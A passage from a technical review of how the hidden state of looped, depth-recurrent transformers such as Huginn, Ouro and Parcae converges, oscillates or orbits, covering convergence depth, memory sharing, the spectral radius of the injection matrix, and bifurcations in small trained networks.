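‖S(Xₜ) − S(Xₜ₋₁)‖ ≤ (κB / √d) ‖Xₜ − Xₜ₋₁‖.

As the steps of the state shrink to zero, the changes in attention must shrink to zero too. The bound is much less useful for estimating when this happens, because B can be large. If normalisation gives the entries of X an average square of 1, then B is about 727 for 100 tokens in Huginn (the square root of 100 × 5,280). With a B that large, the bound allows a sizeable change in attention even when the state changes only slightly.

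Blayney and colleagues also measured the attention patterns directly. They ran each model for eight recurrences and computed the distance between the patterns of every pair of layer passes, averaged over attention heads and questions. For the retrofitted Llama, the result is a 56-by-56 grid. The heatmaps show strong diagonal stripes, which means a layer's pattern is more like its own pattern in other recurrences than like the patterns of other layers.

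The stripes are consistent with the bound, but they aren't evidence that the state has settled, because Ouro's heatmap also has them and its state never reaches a fixed point. A layer with the same weights at every recurrence may attend in much the same way even while its input is still changing. The bound implies that attention settles when the states do, but the converse doesn't hold.

### Convergence depth

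The distances above describe whole texts. To find out when each token settles, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, measured the size of each step relative to the size of the state,

ρ(r, t) = ‖h(r, t) − h(r − 1, t)‖ / ‖h(r − 1, t)‖,

where h(r, t) is the state of token t after recurrence r. They define a token's convergence depth as the first recurrence from which all its steps stay below 2%, up to the end of the run. Their main run had 32 recurrences, and they required at least four small steps at the end.

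Huang and colleagues trained their own model, of the same kind as the original Huginn but much smaller. It has about 100 million parameters excluding embeddings, loops two layers instead of four, and was trained with five recurrences on average. They ran it on eight passages of 2,048 tokens from different sources.

Tokens in the same passage settled at different depths. In a longer run of 64 recurrences, the median depth was 7. A token's position in its document explained very little of the variation. The rank correlation between position and convergence depth was 0.14, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that later tokens always settle later. In individual passages, the correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.47.

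A token can meet the 2% threshold without being near a fixed point. If the steps shrink by a constant factor a, and the latest step has length s, the distance still to go is s · a/(1 − a). After a step of 2%, that is another 2% of the state's size for a = 0.5, but 18% for a = 0.9. Like the classifier, the threshold also accepts small orbits. With a turn of 30° per recurrence, the steps stay below 2% if the radius is just under 4% of the state's size. So convergence depth records when a token has slowed down. Most tokens are probably near their limit by then, but not all.

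Huang and colleagues also ran a much stricter test, with more precise arithmetic and up to 1,024 recurrences. It covered 304 spans of text, each with 1,534 tokens of context and one further token. A span passed only if no token moved by more than 0.001% of its size for eight recurrences in a row and further checks then ruled out cycles. The small Huginn-style model failed on 113 of the 304 spans. A comparison model always trained with five recurrences failed on 98.

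More than a third of spans can fail even when almost all tokens settle, because one token that keeps moving is enough to fail a span. The 113 failures could come from as few as 113 such tokens among some 467,000, or 0.024%, which is close to the 0.02% that Blayney and colleagues found in Huginn without a system prompt. The true share is probably higher, since a moving token can keep later ones moving, and the two figures come from different models and criteria. On the spans that passed, the context took a median of 114 recurrences to meet the strict test in the Huginn-style model, compared with a median of 7 for a single token at the 2% threshold.

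### How a later token can settle first

Huang and colleagues show examples of later tokens that reach the threshold before earlier ones. A later token can't be exactly at rest while the earlier tokens it depends on are moving, but convergence depth doesn't require exact rest, and the dependence may be weak.

Let δᵣ be a token's distance from its limit after r recurrences, and ηᵣ the distance of its context from the context's limit. Huang and colleagues show that

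δᵣ₊₁ ≤ κδᵣ + βηᵣ.

Here κ (not the κ in the attention bound) measures how strongly the token's own displacement carries over to the next recurrence, and β measures how sensitive the token is to changes in its context. If β is small, the token can come close to its limit while ηᵣ is still large.

For example, suppose an earlier token starts at a distance of 1 from its limit, in units of the state's size, and keeps 90% of that distance at each recurrence. Its steps fall below 2% at recurrence 17. A later token also starts at a distance of 1, but at each recurrence it keeps 50% of its own distance and adds a fraction β of the earlier token's. With β = 0.01, its steps fall below 2% at recurrence 6, so it settles 11 recurrences before the token it depends on. It continues to move after that, at the earlier token's slow rate, but those steps are far below 2%. With β = 0.4, both tokens settle at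 recurrence 17.

This may explain why a token's position matters so little. A token that converges slowly delays only the later tokens that depend heavily on it, and many tokens don't depend heavily on any slow token.

The same inequality shows that if κ is below 1 for every context that occurs, and the context converges, then ηᵣ and δᵣ both go to zero. The token therefore reaches the same limit whether its context changes along with it or is fixed at its final value from the start. Huang and colleagues prove this under the assumption that κ is below 1 throughout the region the state visits, which nobody has verified for a full-size model. They did check the conclusion on the spans that passed the strict test, where the two ways of computing the last token's state agreed to about one part in a million. When they froze the context after only five recurrences, the median gap was 3.3% in the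 Huginn-style model and 27% in the model with fixed training depth.

### Replacing the path with its endpoint

Huang and colleagues use this result to save memory. When a transformer generates text, it stores a key vector and a value vector per layer for each earlier token, which later tokens need for attention. A looped model normally stores a new pair at every recurrence. With five recurrences, their models hold 12 pairs per token, but they kept only the last pair for each layer, which leaves four. A new token then attends to the final states of earlier tokens at every recurrence, including its first.

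The table gives GSM8K accuracy for their largest models, with 1.6 billion parameters and five recurrences. The models differ in how many recurrences they had during training, but the average was always about five.

| Recurrences in training | All 12 sets | Last 4 sets only |
|---|---|---|
| Always five | 50.6% | 21.2% |
| Random, as in Huginn | 44.1% | 47.6% |
| Random, with learned probabilities | 47.2% | 36.5% |
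| The same, with a term that keeps the range broad | 50.3% | 47.9% |

These are single training runs, so the small differences may be noise, but the drop from 50.6% to 21.2% is very unlikely to be. The model trained at a fixed depth still seems to have fixed points, since its small version passed the strict test on slightly more spans than the Huginn-style one. However, its state is not close to the fixed point after five recurrences, as the gap of 27% shows. For saving memory, how near the state is to its limit when the model stops matters more than whether a limit exists.

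Even in the Huginn-style model, the median token hasn't settled by recurrence 5. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that sharing at this depth depends on the model tolerating slightly unsettled context rather than on exact convergence. Sharing does less harm at greater depth, as their theory predicts. In the models they tested that were trained with random depths, it raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by up to 0.85% with 5 recurrences and by at most 0.11% with 16 or 32.

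They also trained a smaller network to predict the final state of a prompt directly, without looping. It processed long prompts up to 1.79 times as fast, but average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell by 1.0 to 4.5 points, with the biggest drop in the largest model. So the final state can replace the intermediate states once the model has computed it, but it is harder to obtain without looping.

### Convergence of the prediction

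Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, measured convergence by the model's output instead of its state. After each recurrence the model gives a probability distribution over the next token, and Logan computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between successive distributions,

KL(pᵢ ‖ pᵢ₋₁) = Σ pᵢ(w) log(pᵢ(w) / pᵢ₋₁(w)),

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens w. It is zero if the two distributions are identical. A token counts as still moving if the divergence is above 0.001.

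The main model has only 57.3 million parameters. Logan calls it "135M-class" because it uses about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 135 million. Its layers are arranged like Huginn's, and it was trained with an average of about eight recurrences. Logan trained it once, on 12.9 billion tokens of educational web text.

| Recurrence | Mean KL divergence | Mean change in state | Tokens still moving |
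|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 24.7 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 0.032 | 7.85 | 96.3% |
| 6 | 0.0037 | 2.60 | 72.7% |
| 7 | 0.0014 | 1.52 | 33.0% |
| 8 | 0.00054 | 0.90 | 10.0% |
| 10 | 0.00011 | 0.34 | 1.4% |
| 16 | 0.0000085 | 0.030 | 0.1% |

The median token first passes the test at recurrence 7. Logan gives 6, the last recurrence in which the median token's output still changes noticeably. The average step of the state shrinks by about 44% per recurrence at the start of the table and by about 35% at the end, as expected once the displacements that shrink quickly are gone and the slower ones remain.

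Logan then used the measure as a stopping rule for each token, as Geiping and colleagues had done with Huginn. According to Logan, this matches the quality of eight recurrences for every token with an average of 4.94, or 38% fewer. The detailed results are a little less favourable, because eight recurrences for every token give a loss of 3.189, which the stopping rule reaches only at an average of seven. At an average of five, the rule has a loss of 3.192. Uniform depth needs seven recurrences to reach that loss, so the rule saves about two recurrences per token there.

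The saving is also only theoretical so far. Logan's program ran every token to the maximum depth and ignored the surplus computation, so it was no faster. Logan estimates a speedup of about 1.5 times if the hardware could fill the freed places perfectly.

Logan tried to learn when to stop by training a linear classifier to predict, from a token's current state, whether its most likely next token would still change. The classifier needed an average of 7.99 recurrences to match the quality of eight, so it saved almost no computation. Logan argues that the simple stopping rule works better because it measures the change directly, while the classifier has to guess it from one state. That is plausible, but the two also had different targets, since the classifier was trained on the top prediction and the rule uses the whole distribution. A nonlinear classifier, or one that saw the last two states,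 might do better.

### Whether harder tokens take longer

There is little evidence from ordinary text that difficult tokens need more recurrences, although the slow convergence on "really wronged" in Huginn's plots suggests it. Logan compared types of token and found that spaces stopped first, after 3.58 recurrences on average, followed by numerals (3.81), punctuation (4.16) and words (4.25). In a smaller model trained on simple children's stories, numerals stopped last. Logan attributes this reversal to the data, since the stories contain easy arithmetic, where extra computation helps, while numbers on web pages are often impossible to predict.

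If that is right, it is evidence against a simple link between convergence depth and difficulty. An unpredictable number is among the hardest tokens to predict, yet the model stops early because more computation doesn't help. Convergence depth might instead reflect how much the model can still improve its prediction. Token type is also a poor measure of difficulty, and so is the token's position in the document, which Huang and colleagues used.

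Better evidence comes from an artificial task in which the amount of work required is known. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small looped transformers on sequences of permutations (ways of rearranging a few objects). At each position, the model had to give the combined effect of all permutations so far. For inputs that the model solved, they recorded the first recurrence after which the answer at a position no longer changed.

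The answers settled in order, at a steady speed. When the number of recurrences in training equalled the length of the sequence, the models settled one position per recurrence. They settled two per recurrence when trained with half as many recurrences, and about four when trained with a quarter as many. The 16th answer therefore settled at about recurrence 16, 8 or 4, respectively. To check that the models worked through the sequence in order, Zhang and colleagues replaced the state at one position and recurrence and traced which answers went wrong, and they found that the errors spread at the same speed.

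In these models, answers that depend on more steps take longer, but the time also depends on how many recurrences the model had in training. For some of these permutation problems, a transformer could in principle find all the answers in a fixed number of layers, but the looped models didn't learn to. Position also had a large effect here, unlike in ordinary text, where the correlation was 0.14. This makes sense because each answer builds on every earlier permutation, while a word in a document may depend on only a few earlier words.

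Zhang and colleagues also show why it is worth measuring when a state reaches its fixed point. After that, skipping a recurrence changes nothing, and all later recurrences look alike, whatever happened before. They trained 64 looped models on two simpler tasks, and the models' success on longer inputs ranged from none to complete. In the 50 models with enough solved examples to test, skipping one recurrence never made a correct answer wrong, so the skipping test couldn't be used to distinguish models that did well on longer inputs from those that did poorly.

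For language models, the link between difficulty and convergence depth therefore remains a reasonable guess. To test it directly, one could take questions that need a known number of reasoning steps, keep their wording and length as similar as possible, and check whether the tokens that carry the answer settle later as the number of steps grows.

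## What makes a loop settle

Of Blayney and colleagues' four models, Ouro is the only one without input injection and the only one whose state failed to settle. The models differ in many other ways, so this could be a coincidence, but there is a mathematical reason to expect the link, and experiments that change one part of a model at a time mostly support it.

### How much of the old state survives

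A transformer layer adds an update to its input instead of replacing it. If a model feeds the output of its looped layers straight back into them, one recurrence is therefore

sᵢ = sᵢ₋₁ + N(sᵢ₋₁),

where N is the sum of the layers' updates. In the form that Prairie and colleagues use for Parcae, A sᵢ₋₁ + B e + N(sᵢ₋₁, e), this loop has B = 0, and A is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. All eigenvalues of the identity are 1, so its spectral radius is 1 and the linear part never shrinks a displacement. The state can come to rest only where the updates of all the layers add up to exactly zero.

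The earlier example f(s) = 0.5s + 3 keeps half of the old value, adds 3, and settles at 6. If we keep 90% instead, it settles at 30. If we keep all of it, the number grows by 3 at every step and never settles. In general, if we keep a share a of the old value and add a constant c, the number settles at c/(1 − a) if a is below 1.

Adding the text e to the state s at every recurrence doesn't help the loop settle, because the layers then add their updates to s + e, and A is still the identity. Huginn and the retrofitted models instead join the two vectors and multiply the result by a learned matrix. The layers then add their updates to W₁s + W₂e, where W₁ is the half of the matrix that acts on the old state and W₂ is the half that acts on the text. A is now W₁, which can stabilise the loop because its spectral radius can be below 1.

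W₁ also restrains the non-linear part, because the old state reaches the layers only through W₁. If K is the Jacobian of the layers' updates with respect to their input, the Jacobian of the whole recurrence is (I + K)W₁. Labovich (2026) derives a stability condition of this form in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*. For example, if W₁ halves every vector, small displacements shrink as long as I + K stretches none of them by a factor of two or more.

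### The radius before and after training

Blayney and colleagues show that the usual random starting weights tend to put the spectral radius of A below 1. Suppose each token's state has D numbers, and the entries of W₁ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The circular law, a theorem about large random matrices, implies that the eigenvalues of W₁ fill a disc of radius σ√D in the complex plane. If σ is below 1/√D, the probability that the spectral radius is below 1 approaches 1 as D grows.

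Xavier initialisation, a common choice, sets the variance of the entries to 2 divided by the total number of inputs and outputs. The injection matrix has 2D inputs and D outputs, so the standard deviation of its entries is σ = √(2/(3D)). The radius therefore starts near √(2/3), or about 0.82.

Training could raise the radius again, so Blayney and colleagues also measured it in finished models. It was 0.24 in Huginn, 0.48 in the retrofitted Llama, and 0.45 in TinyLlama and 0.52 in OLMo-2, two other small language models retrofitted in the same way. All four models trained successfully, so the sample would not include runs that diverged.

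The figure for Huginn is also less informative than the others. Huginn normalises its state after every addition, so its update doesn't have the form A s + B e + N. For example, suppose A shrinks a two-dimensional state to 24% of its length and turns it by 30° at each step. Rescaling the state to length 1 after each step undoes the shrinking, so the state circles forever even though A has a spectral radius of 0.24. Injected text could stop the circling by pulling the state towards one direction, but whether it does depends on the size of B e as well as on A. The linear analysis doesn't cover Ouro either, because its state is also normalised.

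### Untrained networks with and without injection

Blayney and colleagues built 12-layer looped models with random weights to separate the effect of the architecture from that of training. They tested the arrangements of normalisation steps from three models, each with and without injection, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

- The retrofitted models use pre-norm, which normalises only the input to each attention or feed-forward step and leaves the state itself alone.
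- Huginn also normalises the state after adding each update.
- Ouro normalises the input and the output of each step, and normalises the state once at the end of each recurrence.

Without injection, no arrangement was stable. With injection, the models settled under most arrangements but not under Ouro's, so adding injection to Ouro might not be enough to make it settle. Blayney and colleagues call this exception curious but don't explain it. One possible reason is that Ouro's layers rescale every update to a standard size, so the updates of an untrained network may be too large for the injection matrix to control.

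Blayney and colleagues also computed the eigenvalues of the block's Jacobian for the pre-norm models and found that injection moved them inside the unit circle. This is better evidence than the radius of A because the full Jacobian includes the non-linear part. But injection doesn't guarantee a fixed point in every such network. When they varied the number of looped layers, some pre-norm models with injection and 16 layers oscillated.

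The pre-norm models without injection looked stable by cosine similarity, which was high between their states and the final state, but the length of the state grew without limit. Each layer normalises its input, so its updates don't grow with the state. A perpendicular update of length 1 turns a state of length 10 by 5.7°, but a state of length 100 by only 0.6°. The direction therefore almost stops changing, even though the state still moves just as far at every recurrence.

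### Keeping the radius below 1 during training

Prairie and colleagues tracked the radius of A while training pre-norm versions of Huginn's design at different learning rates. The radius reached 1 or more in the runs that diverged and stayed below 1 in the others. This alone doesn't show that the larger radius caused the divergence, since a run that is already diverging might also increase the radius. A second experiment, in which they turned a transformer with 140 million parameters into a looped model, is more convincing. Training diverged at first but succeeded when they constrained A.

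In Parcae, A is diagonal, so it multiplies each number in the state by its own factor. For each factor a, the model learns an unrestricted number λ and a positive step size Δ, and computes

a = exp(−Δ exp(λ)).

Since exp(λ) is always positive, the outer exponent is negative and a lies between 0 and 1. With Δ = 1, a is 0.87 when λ is −2, 0.37 when λ is 0, and 0.0006 when λ is 2. Training can therefore adjust how much of each number to keep, but it can't make the linear part amplify anything.

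Prairie and colleagues compared five learning rates between 0.0002 and 0.001. The unconstrained pre-norm model trained successfully only at the lowest rate, a version with a normalised state at the two lowest, and Parcae at all five.

*Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) gets a similar form by scaling the residual connections. A block of L layers adds to the state 2L times. If the model multiplies the old state by α₁ at each addition and by α₂ at the end of the recurrence, the share of it that survives one recurrence is ρ = α₂α₁²ᴸ. With α₁ = 0.99, α₂ = 1 and 12 layers, ρ is 0.99²⁴, or about 79%, so a 1% reduction at each addition removes about 21% of the old state over the whole recurrence.

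| Design of the loop, with pre-norm layers | Matrix A | Spectral radius of A |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | identity | 1 |
| Text added to the state | identity | 1 |
| State and text joined, then multiplied by a learned matrix | half of the learned matrix | unrestricted, typically near 0.82 before training |
| Scaled residual connections | identity times α₂α₁²ᴸ | α₂α₁²ᴸ |
| Parcae | diagonal, with factors between 0 and 1 | below 1 |

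A radius below 1 doesn't stop the state from becoming very large. Prairie and colleagues trained a Parcae model with 1.3 billion parameters. It seemed fine for 150,000 steps, but then its state exploded and its loss spiked. The norms of A and B had stayed stable. The state grew sharply at the first recurrence and changed little over the remaining 23. The researchers traced the jump to a single layer in the prelude, which was producing a huge text vector e. In the linear part of the model, the fixed point is (I − A)⁻¹B e, so if e is ten times as long, the fixed point is ten times as far from the origin, and the state approaches it at the same rate. Normalising e solved the problem.

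The training schedule also matters. Earlier looped models drew one random number of recurrences for each batch of texts, and in Parcae this led to loss spikes that coincided with large jumps between the last two states. Prairie and colleagues drew a separate number for each text, which removed the spikes and made the jumps smaller. In a model with 350 million parameters, this change lowered perplexity from 168 to 18 after one recurrence, but only from 10.24 to 10.11 after 16. A was constrained in both versions, so settling also depended on what the non-linear layers learned.

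### Changing only the radius

Blayney and colleagues tested the radius more directly with Parcae-style models of 140 million parameters. They replaced A with a single number ρ, the same for the whole state, and trained models with ρ fixed at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They also trained a standard Parcae model, which learns its own factors. They varied the number of recurrences randomly during training, with a mean of 8 and a maximum of 16. After training, they ran the models for up to 128 recurrences.

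With ρ = 1, the state kept growing, and perplexity rose at depths beyond those used in training. With the lower values, the size of the state levelled off and perplexity stayed about the same out to 128 recurrences. The model with ρ = 1 also received the text at every recurrence, which supports the view that injection alone isn't enough to stop this growth. The experiment tested no value between 0.75 and 1 and used only small models, so it doesn't show how close to 1 the radius can get before these problems appear.

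The stable models avoid getting worse at greater depth, but they don't keep improving. Prairie and colleagues found the same in their own Parcae models, whose gains flattened out near the average training depth. The loss after T recurrences closely followed

L(T) = L∞ + Z exp(−zT),

where L∞ is the level at which it flattens out, and Z and z are fitted constants. When they fitted the curve only to depths up to the training average, it predicted the loss at greater depths with about a seventh of the error of the best power law. An exponential curve is what we would expect if the state approaches a fixed point at a constant rate and the loss follows the state. Prairie and colleagues call this connection speculative, and they didn't fit the distances between states alongside the losses.

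### Stable, but still dependent on the text

A loop can also be too stable to be useful. Suppose the text only sets the starting state, e, and each recurrence halves the state. The state then approaches 0 for every text. If the loop also adds e at every recurrence, the state approaches 2e, which depends on the text but not on the starting state.

Labovich studies this trade-off in general. For a loop without injection, what happens depends on the spectral radius of the full Jacobian at the fixed point:

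- Below 1, the state can settle, but the effect of a small change in the text on the final state fades exponentially with the number of recurrences.
- Above 1, the iteration practically never ends at the fixed point.
- At exactly 1, convergence is very slow, and the gradients used in training may explode.

Different texts could still lead to different fixed points if their starting states are far enough apart. Under a mild assumption, Labovich proves that for almost all weights the fixed points of such a loop are isolated, so the text can only determine which one of a fixed list the loop reaches. The list may be long, which would make this limitation less serious. The fading gradient is probably the bigger problem, because it makes it hard for the model to learn which texts should lead to which fixed point.

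With injection, the fixed point can move smoothly with the text. If J is the Jacobian of the recurrence R with respect to the state, then

ds*/de = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂R/∂e,

which generally isn't zero even when J has a spectral radius below 1. Stability and dependence on the text then no longer conflict. Ouro avoids the conflict differently, by stopping after four recurrences, when the influence of its starting state has had little time to fade.

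Labovich also trained small looped transformers on chess, sudoku and prefix sums, which are running totals over strings of bits. The prefix-sum models were trained on 32-bit strings and tested on 512-bit strings. Without injection, they got none of the long strings right in any configuration. Models without injection did better on chess and sudoku than on prefix sums, but the best model with injection beat the best one without it on the hard problems of every task.

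Where the text enters also made a difference. Labovich tried a variant in which the text enters at every recurrence but affects only the updates, while the old state passes through unchanged along an identity path. With pre-norm, sudoku models of this kind never reached a fixed point, whereas models with the usual injection could. Models with the usual injection and no normalisation of the state were much less accurate on all three tasks when the spectral radius of the injection matrix was above 1.

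The experiments also provide some evidence about Huginn, which the linear analysis doesn't cover. When Labovich normalised the state as well, all the sudoku states that converged had a full Jacobian with a spectral radius below 1. Leaving the normalisation out of the calculation at the same states raised the radius substantially. Normalisation therefore shrinks displacements as well as stopping the state from growing. The best models with a normalised state beat the best without one by 13 percentage points on sudoku and 4.5 on chess. Most of these models had only one layer, though, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters.

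### Bounded without settling

A radius of A below 1 still doesn't guarantee that the complete loop settles. Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, studied small Parcae-like models that use LayerNorm, a form of normalisation that subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their spread. Because LayerNorm's output is bounded, the non-linear update can never exceed some length b. If A keeps at most a share ρ of each number in the state, then after t recurrences

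‖sₜ‖ ≤ ρᵗ‖s₀‖ + b(1 − ρᵗ)/(1 − ρ).

In the long run the state stays within b/(1 − ρ) of zero. By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous map from a ball to itself has a fixed point, so the loop must have one. Neither the bound nor the existence of a fixed point implies that the iteration converges to one.

For example, the map f(s) = 0.5s − 2 tanh(s) keeps half of the old value and adds an update of size at most 2, so the state can't stay outside the range from −4 to 4. Its fixed point is 0, where the slope is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. Starting from 0.1, the state moves away from 0, changing sign at every step, and ends up alternating between about 1.03 and −1.03. If the coefficient 2 were 1 instead, the slope would be −0.5 and the state would settle at 0. This kind of change in behavior as a weight varies is called a bifurcation.

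Buehlmaier found the same possibility in looped transformers with random weights. Most of them settled, but in a minority the state stayed bounded and hadn't settled after 20,000 recurrences. This shows that the state can circulate endlessly even when the carry (the share ρ that A keeps) is below 1, but we can't infer from random weights how often this happens in trained models.

Even the models that settled did so less directly than the size of A suggests. When all entries had the same carry, the Jacobian at every confirmed fixed point had a spectral radius below 1 but a spectral norm above 1. Some displacements therefore grow at first and shrink only later. A larger carry makes the settled state larger, roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ), and LayerNorm makes the layers less sensitive to a given displacement when the state is large. The two effects nearly balance, so the sensitivity of the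 update is about k(1 − ρ) for some constant k. The sum of the carry and this sensitivity, which bounds the growth in one recurrence, is then

ρ + k(1 − ρ) = 1 + (k − 1)(1 − ρ).

With k above 1, as the measurements imply, the bound approaches 1 as the carry grows but never drops below it.

The carry also limits how fast the loop can converge. Adding the same amount to all of a token's numbers doesn't change LayerNorm's output, so the layers' updates stay the same and only the carry shrinks such a displacement. The carry ρ is therefore an eigenvalue of the full Jacobian, and the loop can't settle faster than ρᵗ in that direction. This argument doesn't apply to RMSNorm, which Parcae uses, because RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean. In random networks with a carry of 0.9, the gap between the full spectral radius and 1 shrank with the state's width d, roughly as d^(−2/3), so a state eight times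 as wide had about a quarter of the gap.

In trained models, settling did not reliably predict a correct answer. Buehlmaier trained models on a task that requires copying information over several recurrences. In one model, training made the fixed point more stable, but the model gave the right answer only within a few recurrences of its training depth and had lost it by the time the state settled. With a constant number of recurrences in training, the models learned the task equally well with a carry fixed at 0.5, 0.02 or 0. When the number varied at random, as in Huginn and Parcae, models with a carry of 0.5 still learned the task, but models with 0.02 or 0 only guessed.

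## Orbits: how rotation arises and whether it does any work

A state that stays bounded without settling can jump back and forth between two sides of a fixed point, as in the one-dimensional example above. In more dimensions, it can also rotate around the fixed point. The mathematics explains fairly well why it rotates. Testing whether the rotation contributes to the model's answer requires an intervention, and the existing experiments of this kind use small models that solve puzzles.

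### Where rotation comes from

A displacement can turn only if the Jacobian isn't symmetric. In a symmetric matrix, the a-th number affects the b-th exactly as the b-th affects the a-th, and all eigenvalues are real, so displacements grow, shrink or change sign along fixed directions. The matrix with rows (0.9, −0.2) and (0.2, 0.9) isn't symmetric. A rise in the first number raises the second, while a rise in the second lowers the first. Its eigenvalues are 0.9 + 0.2i and 0.9 − 0.2i, so each recurrence turns a displacement by 12.5° and shrinks it to 92% of its length. Asymmetry alone isn't enough for rotation. The earlier matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) is far from symmetric, but its only eigenvalue is real because the second number affects the first without the first affecting the second.

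Training has no particular tendency to make a transformer's Jacobians symmetric, and their eigenvalues are normally complex. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) treats each layer of an ordinary transformer as one step of a dynamical system. In all three models studied, including Llama 3.1 8B, about 98% of the eigenvalues of a layer's average Jacobian came in complex pairs. That is close to the share expected in a random matrix. An n × n matrix with independent normal entries has about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues, so at Llama's width about 51 of the 4,096 would be real and 98.8% complex. The residual connection adds the identity matrix, which shifts all the eigenvalues by 1 but doesn't change how many are complex.

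Rotation also appears without training. Buehlmaier iterated a loop of eight numbers with random weights and no attention. When the weights were small enough for the loop to settle, the path still curved as it approached its endpoint. The cosine between the first step and later steps fell from 1 through 0 to −0.63 and then rose.

A designer can also build rotation into the loop. In Parcae, the linear part of the loop can only shrink each number in the state. *Rotate the Loop* (2026) instead groups these numbers into pairs, turns each pair by a learned angle, and multiplies it by a learned factor below 1. The linear part of this loop therefore makes the state spiral inwards.

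### From a spiral to a lasting circle

A linear loop circles forever only if its complex pair of eigenvalues has an absolute value of exactly 1, which trained weights would hit only by coincidence. A non-linear loop can keep circling much more easily, because it only needs displacements to grow near the fixed point and shrink further away, so that the state settles at a distance in between.

Suppose each recurrence turns the state by a fixed angle and changes its distance r from the fixed point to

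(1 + μ)r − r³.

Close to the fixed point, r³ is negligible and each step multiplies the distance by 1 + μ, the absolute value of each eigenvalue in the complex pair. If μ is −0.01, the state spirals into the fixed point. If μ is 0.01, the fixed point still exists but repels nearby states, and the distance stops changing where μr = r³, at r = √μ = 0.1. A state that starts at a distance of 0.02 spirals outwards to this circle, and one that starts at 0.3 spirals inwards to it.

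This change, in which a complex pair of eigenvalues passes an absolute value of 1 and a closed curve appears around the fixed point, is a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation. Sisodia and Jalan (2024), in *Dynamical analysis of a parameter-aware reservoir computer*, note that it is also called a "Hopf bifurcation for maps", after its continuous-time counterpart. If the angle per step is a rational fraction of a full turn, the state returns to the same points repeatedly. Otherwise, it never repeats exactly and eventually comes arbitrarily close to every point on the curve.

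The closed curve can also repel nearby states. *Flip and Neimark-Sacker Bifurcations in a Coupled Logistic Map System* (2020) gives the standard terms, supercritical for an attracting curve and subcritical for a repelling one. In the example, replacing −r³ with +r³ and setting μ to −0.01 gives a repelling circle of radius 0.1. States inside it spiral into the fixed point, while states outside it move away until some other effect stops them. On the same text, a model with such a curve could settle from one random start and keep moving from another.

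The attracting case matches one feature of Huginn's plots fairly well. Each token reached the same orbit from several random starts, as we would expect if the weights and the text determined the radius. In a slowly decaying linear spiral, the radius would depend on the start. But an earlier token that was circling could also push a later one onto the same path every time, so the match doesn't identify the cause.

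The example also shows why lasting circles are easy to miss or to confuse with spirals. Just past the bifurcation the radius is small and grows only as √μ, so Blayney and colleagues' classifier can label a state that circles forever as a fixed point. States also approach the circle slowly. With μ = 0.01, states that start at distances of 0.02 and 0.3 from the center are at about 0.03 and 0.12 after 50 recurrences, and at about 0.08 and 0.10 after 200.

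Damping can stop an oscillation without moving the fixed point. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* describes a small looped puzzle solver, the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), whose state sometimes stayed in a small region without converging. The paper attributes this to an eigenvalue with an absolute value of at least 1 and a real part below 1, and uses damping to fix it. Each recurrence then moves the state only a fraction η of the way to the block's output, which turns an eigenvalue λ into 1 + η(λ − 1). With η = 0.5, an eigenvalue of −1.1 becomes −0.05, and the alternation vanishes almost at once. A slowly turning pair such as 0.95 ± 0.4i, which has an absolute value of 1.03, becomes 0.975 ± 0.2i, with an absolute value of 0.995. The state now converges, but its distance from the fixed point shrinks by only about half a percent per recurrence.

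### Equal accuracy, different dynamics

Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, identified a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation in trained looped transformers. The networks are tiny, with one token and a state of 16 numbers. Each network receives a positive or negative number as evidence and must output its sign. In some trials the evidence disappears partway through, so the network has to remember its decision. The training objective also penalises a state that is still moving. All 15 networks in a first set reached 100% accuracy on new trials.

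A network that remembers a decision would typically have two stable fixed points, one for each answer. Kim took the fixed point for the wrong answer and followed it while strengthening the evidence against it. Four main things could happen:

- In a fold, the fixed point meets an unstable fixed point and both disappear. A real eigenvalue reaches 1 as they meet.
- In a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, the fixed point remains but becomes unstable, and the state keeps moving near it.
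- In a rigid network, the fixed point stays stable over the whole range of evidence tested.
- A monostable network has only one stable fixed point to begin with.

Kim then trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, with the evidence disappearing in half of the trials. Five had a fold, one had a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, one was rigid and three were monostable. All ten were 100% accurate. Eight had their final type by training step 250, although the loss later fell by a further factor of 4 to 24. The starting weights also mattered much more than the task in the first set of 15 networks, where changing how often the evidence disappeared, with the same starting weights, changed the type only twice.

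In the Neimark–Sacker network, the eigenvalue pair that crossed the unit circle was 0.9886 ± 0.1504i. Its absolute value is √(0.9886² + 0.1504²), which is 1 to four decimal places. The angle is arctan(0.1504/0.9886), or 0.151 radians (8.7°), so a full turn takes about 42 recurrences. At this speed, Huginn's state would complete only three-quarters of a turn in the 32 recurrences of an average training run, and its path would look like an open arc on a plot. It would complete about three turns in 128 recurrences. Blayney and colleagues' classifier requires two cycles, so it would need a window of at least 83 recurrences to label this motion an orbit.

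The orbit in Kim's network surrounds the wrong answer, so it doesn't help the network find the right one. The fixed point became unstable when the evidence reached 0.0386, but in tests of up to 250,000 iterations, the state kept moving near it and escaped only when the evidence was 29% stronger. The rotation also isn't necessary, since networks with a fold do the task equally well.

The type of bifurcation does affect how long the network takes to leave the wrong answer. Just beyond a fold, this time is proportional to 1/√ε, where ε is the distance beyond the fold, so quartering the distance doubles the time. Kim predicted the constant of proportionality from the network's derivatives at the fold, and in seven networks the measured value was within a few percent of the prediction. The Neimark–Sacker network followed no such rule, which makes the number of recurrences it needs harder to predict.

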